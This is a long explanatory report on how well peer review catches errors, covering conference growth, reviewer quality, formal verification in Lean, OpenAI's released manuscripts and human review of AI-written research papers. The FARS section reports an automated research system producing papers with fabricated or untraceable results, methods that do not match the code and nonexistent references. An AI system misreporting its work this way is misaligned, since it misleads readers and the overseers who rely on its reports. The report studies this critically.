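Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Other conferences have grown too. ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025. The computer vision conference CVPR received 16,092 for 2026, up 24% in a year, as the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports. AAAI, a broad AI conference, had nearly 29,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

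The number of reviewers has kept pace:

| NeurIPS | 2014 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers | 1,474 | More than 8,000 | 20,518 |
| Submissions per reviewer | 1.1 | About 1.1 | 1.1 |

Each paper needs at least three reviews, so the average reviewer in 2025 must have handled a little over three papers, compared with four for most reviewers in 2014. The load per person at NeurIPS has therefore hardly changed, although many of the same people may now review for more conferences. Finding enough qualified and willing reviewers is the bigger problem. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from lists of its best past reviewers, to assess proposals for its 2026 workshops, and only 353 agreed.

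There is no clear sign that growth has made decisions noisier. Disagreement at NeurIPS was about the same in 2021 as in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size. Huang used public review scores to simulate two committees for each ICLR paper from 2017 to 2025. He estimates that they would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. His method somewhat underestimates disagreement, giving 21.9% where the NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%. Even if disagreement stayed steady, reviewers could be detecting a smaller share of errors, as the example of the 100 flawed papers shows.

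Reviewers at these conferences don't have time for the kind of check that exposed coding errors in economics papers. The Institute for Replication's checks take an average of 13 working days per article. At that rate, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would have taken each reviewer about 14 days, and checking only the 5,290 accepted papers would have taken a little over three. Even then, the right experts would have to be available, and some experiments need expensive computers to rerun.

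### Who reviews the papers

Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing in academia, usually without pay. The NeurIPS chairs write that recruiting on a larger scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. In 2025 they had to recruit more self-nominated area chairs, so more area chairs were new to the role.

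Conferences match papers to reviewers partly by software, which compares each submission with reviewers' publications, and partly by bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Bidding helps people choose work they understand, but it also lets dishonest researchers arrange to review their friends' papers. After discussion of these collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts, NeurIPS gave less weight to bids in 2025 and relied more on the software. The chairs expected this to introduce different errors but thought the change was worthwhile.

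Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that growth has worsened the match between papers and reviewers. Matching is harder for new subjects, because a field that barely existed a few years ago has few experienced reviewers. The chairs say that even experienced reviewers may struggle with such topics.

The NeurIPS handbook also does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, which includes any code and data that authors submit. Reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" and that the mathematics and other details "were not carefully checked". Only a 5 means that the reviewer checked them carefully. The handbook advises area chairs to judge the review rather than the confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

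Some reviewers are also tired. The 2025 chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores to end long arguments with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. A reviewer can therefore give a high score and still have doubts about the paper. In 2014, reviewers who missed the deadline wrote shorter, more favourable reviews and were less confident, though Cortes and Lawrence could not tell whether this affected agreement between the committees.

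NeurIPS now penalises reviewers who neglect their work. Late reviewers can't see the reviews of their own papers until they finish, and in 2025 the conference rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. These rules should produce more reviews on time, but a punctual review can still miss an error. In 2025 some area chairs presented evidence of serious problems that reviewers had overlooked, and NeurIPS rejected the papers despite their high scores.

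### What predicts a good review

Conferences would benefit from knowing in advance who will review well, but researchers at medical journals have had little success in predicting this. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* answered questions about their background. Editors had rated each of their 2,856 reviews from 1 to 5.

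Most of the characteristics predicted little. Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal, and having led a funded research project made no significant difference. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did somewhat better. Those who had reviewed grant applications also did somewhat better, as did those who had sat on editorial boards, but in each case on only one of the two measures. Members of ethics committees did worse. A statistical model using all this information could barely separate good reviews from poor ones. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would have identified the acceptable one about 52% of the time.

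The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly performed badly, and editors rated 93% of the reviews as acceptable. This left little variation in review quality to explain, so background may matter more among unscreened reviewers. Conferences that recruit thousands of newcomers are closer to having an unscreened pool.

Spending longer on a review doesn't seem to make it better, at least by editors' standards. Callaham and Tercier summarise a 1998 study by Black and colleagues of reviews for 420 manuscripts at the BMJ, in which the time reviewers said they had spent did not predict the quality of their reviews. Being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics did predict quality, but together they explained only 2% of the variation. A reviewer who rushes may still do worse. People who know a subject may finish quickly while others need hours to understand the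 same paper, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

Age is one of the more consistent predictors of reviewers' performance, and younger reviewers tend to do better. In another study that Callaham and Tercier describe, the ratings of radiology reviewers fell with age, most sharply at around 60. The study compared different people and didn't track how individuals changed, but it fits Callaham's separate finding that reviewers' performance falls over time. Younger reviewers may have fewer other duties or be keener to impress an editor. The finding is only mildly encouraging for machine-learning conferences, because the "young" reviewers in these studies were typically qualified doctors, not graduate students.

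All these studies measured editors' ratings of review quality, not the number of errors reviewers found. The two are related, but an editor who can tell whether a review is clear, courteous and thorough will not mark it down for missing an error that the editor has also missed. The trials with planted errors avoid this problem, and they offer little evidence that short courses help reviewers find more errors.

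### Fabricated references as a test of close reading

The fabricated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers, mentioned earlier, are a rough test of how closely reviewers read. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and reported at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of them (about 1%). One paper had 15. GPTZero also found more than 50 fabricated references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

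A reviewer can catch a fabricated reference without the data or the code, and some of these were easy to spot. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others had links that led nowhere, or identification numbers with the letter X in place of missing digits. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

The count has several weaknesses as a measure of reviewing. GPTZero sells a citation checker and used the findings to promote it, so it had a reason to look for as many cases as possible. The count does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated references reviewers caught. Authors may also have added some of the references after acceptance, when NeurIPS lets them revise the paper and add a page.

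A reviewer can skip the bibliography and still check the main argument carefully. Most fabricated references would not change a paper's conclusion, so they aren't subtle errors in the sense used here. But a reviewer who looked up the sources for a paper's main claims would have noticed any that didn't exist. In these 51 papers, either nobody looked up the fabricated references or the authors failed to correct them.

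### Submissions and reviews at *Organization Science*

Journals outside computer science are also receiving more papers. In April 2026 the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, published an analysis of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from a five-year period. They used the AI-text detector Pangram and treated the first two years, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as a baseline. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* summarises the results.

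Submissions to the journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, while the quality of the writing has declined. The journal rejects most of the additional papers, many before they reach a referee. This protects referees' time but moves work to the editors, who have to decide quickly which papers deserve a full review. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

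The editors also found that more than 30% of reviews used AI to some degree, though that figure depends on the accuracy of the AI detector. These reviews were harder to read than the others and focused more on theory and less on data. If referees who use AI pay less attention to the data, they may miss more errors in methods and analysis, but the editors did not measure how many errors were found in reviews with or without AI.

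## Refereed proofs, from the Kepler conjecture to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A mathematical proof usually contains everything a referee needs to check it, unlike the report of an experiment. Mathematics referees may also take longer, sometimes years for a technical paper. They still miss errors, and some proofs are too long for any panel to check completely.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of it by his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the infinite number of possible arrangements to about 5,000 local ones and used computers to rule out anything denser than the pyramid, which meant solving about 100,000 optimisation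 problems. The proof consisted of roughly 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees, led by the geometer Gábor Fejes Tóth. They tested many of its claims, some of which took weeks to check, and found each one correct. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it, because they could not check all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". Fejes Tóth compared the panel to referees in experimental science, who can only check that a report is consistent and cannot certify the experiment itself.

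The *Annals* published the written part of the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to have computers check every logical step. He expected it to take about 20 person-years. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, more than 11 years after he began, and 22 authors described the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017).

Flyspeck showed that the panel had been right about the theorem, but it checked a reorganised version of the proof, so it did not confirm every line the referees had read. In 2010 Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which overturned the theorem.

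### Voevodsky's two errors

The Kepler referees knew what they had failed to check. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described a more worrying case in his essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). In 1999 and 2000 he gave lectures based on a paper he had written in the early 1990s, while Pierre Deligne, another eminent mathematician, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma (an intermediate result) was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated.

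Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006. Groups of mathematicians had studied the original paper in seminars since 1993 and built on it without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky thought this happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

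His other error lasted even longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that the main result of a paper Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov wrote in 1989 was false. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing it until 2013. Simpson had detected the error, but until then it was unclear to Voevodsky and others which of the two papers contained the mistake.

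These experiences helped to persuade Voevodsky that mathematicians should check their proofs by computer.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof, following the mathematician David Hilbert, as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones: if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" are on the list, *B* may be added. Each step can be checked without insight, though checking the whole list takes patience.

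Lean, the proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, lets people write proofs more briefly and fills in the small steps itself. Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. For whole numbers *m*, *n*, *a* and *b*, if *m* is twice *a* and *n* is twice *b*, then *m* + *n* is twice (*a* + *b*). The last two lines are the proof. The first replaces *m* and *n* with 2*a* and 2*b*, which leaves 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) to prove. The second uses a rule from Lean's library to multiply out the brackets, which turns the right-hand side into 2*a* + 2*b*. The two sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof.

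If the author had mistakenly typed 2 * (a * b) in the statement, Lean would have marked the last line as an error, no matter how famous the author was, because the brackets would contain no sum to multiply out.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, makes the final check. A reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

### What people still have to check

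The kernel can accept a theorem that depends on unproved claims, but a reader can check for some of these mechanically. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post by the Italian company noze, explains two ways this can happen. An author can add an assumption as a new axiom instead of proving it, but one command in Lean lists all the axioms behind a theorem. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will then accept everything built on that step, but such gaps are easy to search for.

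Checking that the formal statement means what the paper claims is harder. Flyspeck's final theorem concerns points at least 2 units apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. It states that a ball of radius *r* contains at most π*r*³/√18 of these points, plus an allowance proportional to *r*² for those near the edge. If somebody had typed 4 instead of 2, the points would be so thinly spread that a short volume argument would prove the bound. The proof assistant would accept that proof too, although it would have almost nothing to do with Kepler's question.

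Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 if both are of the type used above. Lean therefore accepts the theorem that *n* − 1 is never negative, even though 0 − 1 is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. A mathematician who knows Lean will expect this, but someone who reads only the English summary may not.

Even when a formal statement is correct, the written proof may not match the formal one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that the two do not correspond (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's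 approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026).

Hansen thinks the code describes a valid solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check doesn't show that the arguments in the paper are correct. A mathematician who uses a lemma from the paper could repeat a mistake, as Voevodsky's readers did.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more general doubt in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. Most mathematicians already rely on authority when they cite a refereed theorem without reading its proof. Lean at least makes what they rely on more specific, because a reader has to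 trust the kernel, the axioms and a statement that may be a few lines long, instead of a referee's attention to hundreds of pages.

### How often mathematical papers contain errors

Proof assistants have covered only a small part of mathematics, so nobody can use them to count the errors in published papers. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and four colleagues tried another method. They asked the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv and look for counterexamples, meaning cases in which a theorem fails. For example, 9 is a counterexample to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. Gehrunger summarises the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

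| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Wording that is literally wrong although the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error that requires reworking a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Papers on arXiv need not have passed any review, so these figures do not show how many errors referees miss. They also count only errors that a counterexample can expose. A search for counterexamples will not find a wrong proof of a true theorem, so the share of papers with a seriously flawed proof could be a good deal higher than 5.95%.

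False alarms would make the true rate lower. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was "verified and classified by severity", but he does not say whether people or another model did this. This matters because false alarms can survive a model's recheck. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues used on machine-learning papers rechecked its own findings, and human experts still confirmed only 83.2% of those they examined. If the same share of Gehrunger's major findings were right, the rate in the older papers would be about 5%. But a counterexample is easier to verify than most criticisms, because a reader can often substitute it into the theorem and see whether the theorem fails.

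The fall from 5.95% to 1.46% rests on very few papers. The percentages correspond to 39 papers in the older group and two in the newer one, where the earlier rate would have produced about eight. The 95% confidence interval for the newer group's rate is about 0.2% to 5.2%. The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, especially as the share of papers with no finding at all also rose, but its size is very uncertain.

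Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting a paper and correct what it finds, as colleagues have told him they do. He also suggests that a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged the use of AI. If he is right, part of the apparent improvement would come from the model missing more errors. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by comparing papers whose authors ran an AI check with papers whose authors did not, or by planting errors in AI-written proofs.

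### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. Each family may include several proofs or consequences of the same result. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the claims concern famous questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers.

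About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Information Age (2026) puts the number at 300, which leaves roughly 420 without one. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. That share may be lower than the 58% without a formal proof because OpenAI counts some other kind of check as full verification. OpenAI warned from the start that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

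Formal verification seems to be unevenly spread across the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on number theory and Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that just one of those had a formal verification. At the overall rate, about three of the seven would have had one.

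On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Few mathematicians could referee work on the subject of one of the withdrawn papers, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*.

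The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would have caught the wrong sign if the mistake was in the proof and not in the formal statement. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Holding back the others would have avoided this withdrawal.

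OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Its description of the changes, quoted by Retraction Watch, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation. The description does not show how many of the original claims were false, but Information Age reports that OpenAI amended several papers because mistakes had invalidated their results.

### Who found the errors

News reports differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, reports that experts detected a significant error and that the withdrawals followed. Both could be true, since the experts may have been mathematicians employed by OpenAI, or an outsider may have written to the company during the audit. Without a dated account from whoever noticed the error first, we can't tell who found it.

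Who found the error affects what one should conclude about the other manuscripts. If OpenAI's staff found it, they were still checking after publication and may have examined some papers more closely than outsiders could. If outsiders found it within a day, many readers were looking and at least one could follow a difficult argument. In either case, the error got past whatever checks OpenAI made before release.

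Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to catch the company in a mistake and would otherwise have found many more errors by now. The argument has some merit, since critics had an unusually strong motive to search. But he was writing soon after the release, and people can only find errors in papers they have read. Voevodsky's readers used his paper for years and had good reason to want it to be right, yet they missed the error in the lemma.

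Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about those not formalised in Lean. If major errors were as common in the roughly 420 unformalised results as in Gehrunger's older arXiv papers, about 25 would have one. The true number could be much higher or lower, because nobody has measured the error rate of OpenAI's model on such problems.

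An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had given OpenAI recommendations about publishing such work. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, so Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) seems to be wrong in describing the breakthroughs as confirmed by the group. The Czech broadcaster ČT24, in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* (2026), quotes the group's description of the release as a beginning, not the completion, of human understanding.

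### Why some experts could not read the papers

Many of the first reactions were about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

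One explanation is the task the model was given. The part of the prompt that Mowshowitz quotes told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open", and a correct argument that no human reader can follow would meet that instruction. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and promised better exposition and citations in future releases. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

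The collection was also hard to navigate. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complains in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that he scrolled through a long list of papers before realising it was only a fraction of the total. A commenter on his post describes a paper on a standard model of magnetism that replaced the usual grid of points with something called a "Brownian regulator" and claimed the two were equivalent. The commenter found the proofs unclear and became suspicious, but did not call the result nonsense.

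A referee in this position cannot tell a correct argument that is badly explained from a wrong one. Rejecting the paper would keep any error out of the journal, but it would not show whether the theorem is true. Woit also says he read on X that some of the proofs are simply wrong, but he does not identify them, so this is weak evidence.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that such a release is a mistake even if the proofs are correct. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. That process needs human attention, which is scarce, and they think hundreds of unread proofs will use it up without adding to people's understanding.

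Their argument is convincing about understanding but weaker about reliability. The mistake in Voevodsky's lemma survived years of seminars and use, which is the process they describe. The Kepler referees ran out of energy on one paper. But Hansen's comparison shows that people are still needed to check whether a formal proof matches a written one.

People also have to judge whether a result is new, because Lean checks only whether a theorem follows from the axioms. In August 2026 an OpenAI paper on group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge. Scientific American reports that, on closer reading, he and some colleagues found it less novel than it had seemed, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

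A proof also can't show how the model produced it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

### Claims that followed the release

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released its model's output for two of them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so for now outside mathematicians cannot check it for errors. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

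Alexander Levi reports in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (*Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, "Mathematics with AI has sped up") that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, have said they are fully confident that the code is correct.

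This is stronger assurance than the Kepler referees could give after four years, but no written proof exists for anyone to referee. Another Anthropic researcher has cut the code to about 300,000 lines, still far too many for a person to absorb. Such cases are also rare so far. According to a count by the website MLQ.ai, cited by Levi, the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs by 30 November. On Terence Tao's blog, mathematicians have started a project to turn the machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis into text people can understand.

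## AI-written papers read by human experts

AI systems also write papers about experiments, and no proof assistant can check those. Human experts have judged several sets of these papers. Some saw only the finished paper, while others had the full research record or had already spent months on the same question.

### A workshop paper by the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Given a broad topic in machine learning, it proposes ideas, discards those too similar to existing work, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from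 an AI system but not which ones.

One of the three papers described a failed attempt to help neural networks generalise. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, so the workshop organisers never made a formal decision. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

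The test was not very demanding, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and welcomed negative results. If each of three papers had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, the chance of at most one acceptance would be 22%, so the system's result was a little below average but is weak evidence of its real level. The developers had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, so the result doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper.

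The developers reviewed the papers more critically, and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives an example of a citation error, in which the system credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 work by someone else. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the developers, calls the papers "okay but not great" and says that their reasoning did not fit together well. He estimates that each paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140 to produce.

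Lu and colleagues list more serious faults among the system's common failures, including code that does not correctly implement the paper's main idea. Referees can't see this from the paper alone. The developers had screened the three papers for it before submitting them, so the experiment did not test whether the workshop's reviewers would have caught such a fault.

### The FARS deployment

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that ran continuously, with nobody selecting its best work. The company Analemma ran the system, called FARS (Fully Automated Research System), for 417 hours, and it wrote 166 papers about AI. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, which is close to what ERROR pays a reviewer, before any bonus, to check one paper. Analemma suggested nine topics, but FARS could choose others. The largest of these additional topics was AI safety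 and alignment, with 13 papers.

FARS divides each project among AI agents that propose a hypothesis, plan the experiments, run them and write the paper. It saves the plans, code, logs and results, and it writes up failed hypotheses as well as successful ones. Before finishing a paper, it compares the numbers in the draft with the saved results and looks for overstated claims.

Analemma selected 88 volunteers to review the papers, and all of them had reviewed before. Of these, 55 submitted 282 valid reviews, covering 140 papers. They chose which papers to review and had access to the code, logs and raw output. Their instructions were to check each paper's claims against this record and to look for eight kinds of integrity problem.

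The reviewers also rated the papers on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance and 10 is the maximum. The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

The reviewers formally flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews (16.7%), which covered 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). They described problems much more often than they flagged them, because the instructions reserved flags for deception and for claims that the record contradicted. Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments:

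| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or poorly reasoned writing | 31 | 4 |
| Methods that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that contradict the logs or have no source in them | 21 | 16 |
| References that don't exist or don't support the claim | 16 | 13 |
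| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

FARS is supposed to trace every number to its source before it finishes a paper, so it is surprising that 21 reviews describe fabricated or untraceable results. Its papers evidently still need outside checks.

Tang and colleagues write that the reviewers reliably caught the gravest failures, but the study can't show this, because nobody knows how many they missed. The flag counts suggest that they missed some. The 39 flagged papers received 47 flags, so at most eight papers received more than one. If reviewers flagged single-review papers at the average rate, about 31 of the 39 had two or three reviewers. In roughly three quarters of these, only one reviewer raised a flag, although the others had the same code and logs. But some flags may have been false alarms, and reviewers may have disagreed about what deserved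 one, as the two NeurIPS committees did about ethical problems.

The reviewers were not entirely independent either. Two of them work for Analemma and are also authors of *FARS*.

### Did the better papers have fewer problems?

Reviewers who gave a paper a low rating flagged integrity problems much more often than those who gave it a high one. The two right-hand columns of the table show two extreme explanations. In the first, reviewers caught every problem, so the flags show how common problems were. In the second, 45% of papers at every rating had a problem (a figure chosen for illustration), and reviewers caught fewer of the problems in papers they liked.

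| Rating | Reviews | Reviews with a flag | Papers with a problem, if reviewers caught them all | Problems caught, if 45% of papers had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 (43.5%) | 43.5% | 97% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 (22.3%) | 22.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 (10.2%) | 10.2% | 23% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 (2.0%) | 2.0% | 4% |

Both explanations fit the data equally well. If the first is right, a high rating from an expert is good evidence that a paper is honest, but if the second is right, the papers that people are most likely to use are no more honest than the rest.

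Tang and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe integrity problems as concentrated in the weakest papers. This is plausible, since a failed experiment could lead to both a poor paper and invented results. But differences in how closely reviewers read can produce a similar pattern even when the papers don't differ. In Baxt's 1998 experiment, all the reviewers read the same manuscript, and those who recommended rejection found more than twice as many major errors as those who recommended acceptance.

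The fall in FARS is much steeper, from 43.5% to 2.0%, so attention alone probably doesn't explain it. Flags can also lower ratings directly, because a reviewer who discovers that a paper's results are invented is unlikely to recommend acceptance, however good the paper seemed before. Flags would then be rare among high ratings even if reviewers searched every paper equally hard and problems were just as common in papers that otherwise looked strong.

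The reviewers' confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 4.30 for papers rated 0 and 3.46 for papers rated 6. This doesn't settle the question, because reviewers may have checked the better papers less thoroughly, or it may just be easier to be sure that a bad paper is bad.

The published data can't separate these explanations, because the same person gave both the rating and the flag, and nobody planted errors or compiled an independent list of the real ones. For example, one paper was about reducing the computation language models need to process long texts. Its three reviewers rated it 6, 6 and 4, and one flagged a problem in its code or logs, so at least one reviewer who gave it a 6 had the same files and flagged nothing. Analemma later chose it as one of three papers to post on arXiv, after a brief human check that included its consistency with the record. Either the flag was a false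 alarm or several people missed a real problem.

A better test would have one group rate the papers and a second group, without knowing the ratings, spend a fixed time checking each paper against its record. If researchers also planted the same faults in highly rated and poorly rated papers, they could measure directly whether people check highly rated papers less well. Analemma has released the papers and most of the reviews, so other researchers could start with those.

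### Judges who had already studied the question

Kirgis and colleagues looked for judges who knew the subject as well as possible. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent receives the main research question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's attempt as if reviewing it for a conference.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

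The agents did all the programming without human help, apart from a fix to the software that ran them, but the judges rejected both papers. The judges scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. A second attempt at the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same weaknesses.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the paper on tabular data. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not beat existing methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen knew from his own work that the tested signals don't help, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". He also recognised that the method the agent recommended was either identical to one published method or part of another. A referee who did not know those methods might have accepted it as new.

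David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personality. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, because a model may pick up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way. The agent had also failed to produce certain harmful behaviours it wanted to study. Africa knew that these are difficult to produce and thought the small training datasets were largely responsible. Someone without this experience might have taken the failure as evidence about the models rather than the experiment.

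These judges already knew the obvious approaches, the earlier literature, the usual reasons experiments fail, and which weaknesses mattered most. The agents had consulted AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the same criticisms as the judges but mixed them in with numerous minor ones. The agents treated every criticism as similarly important and responded mostly by adding caveats.

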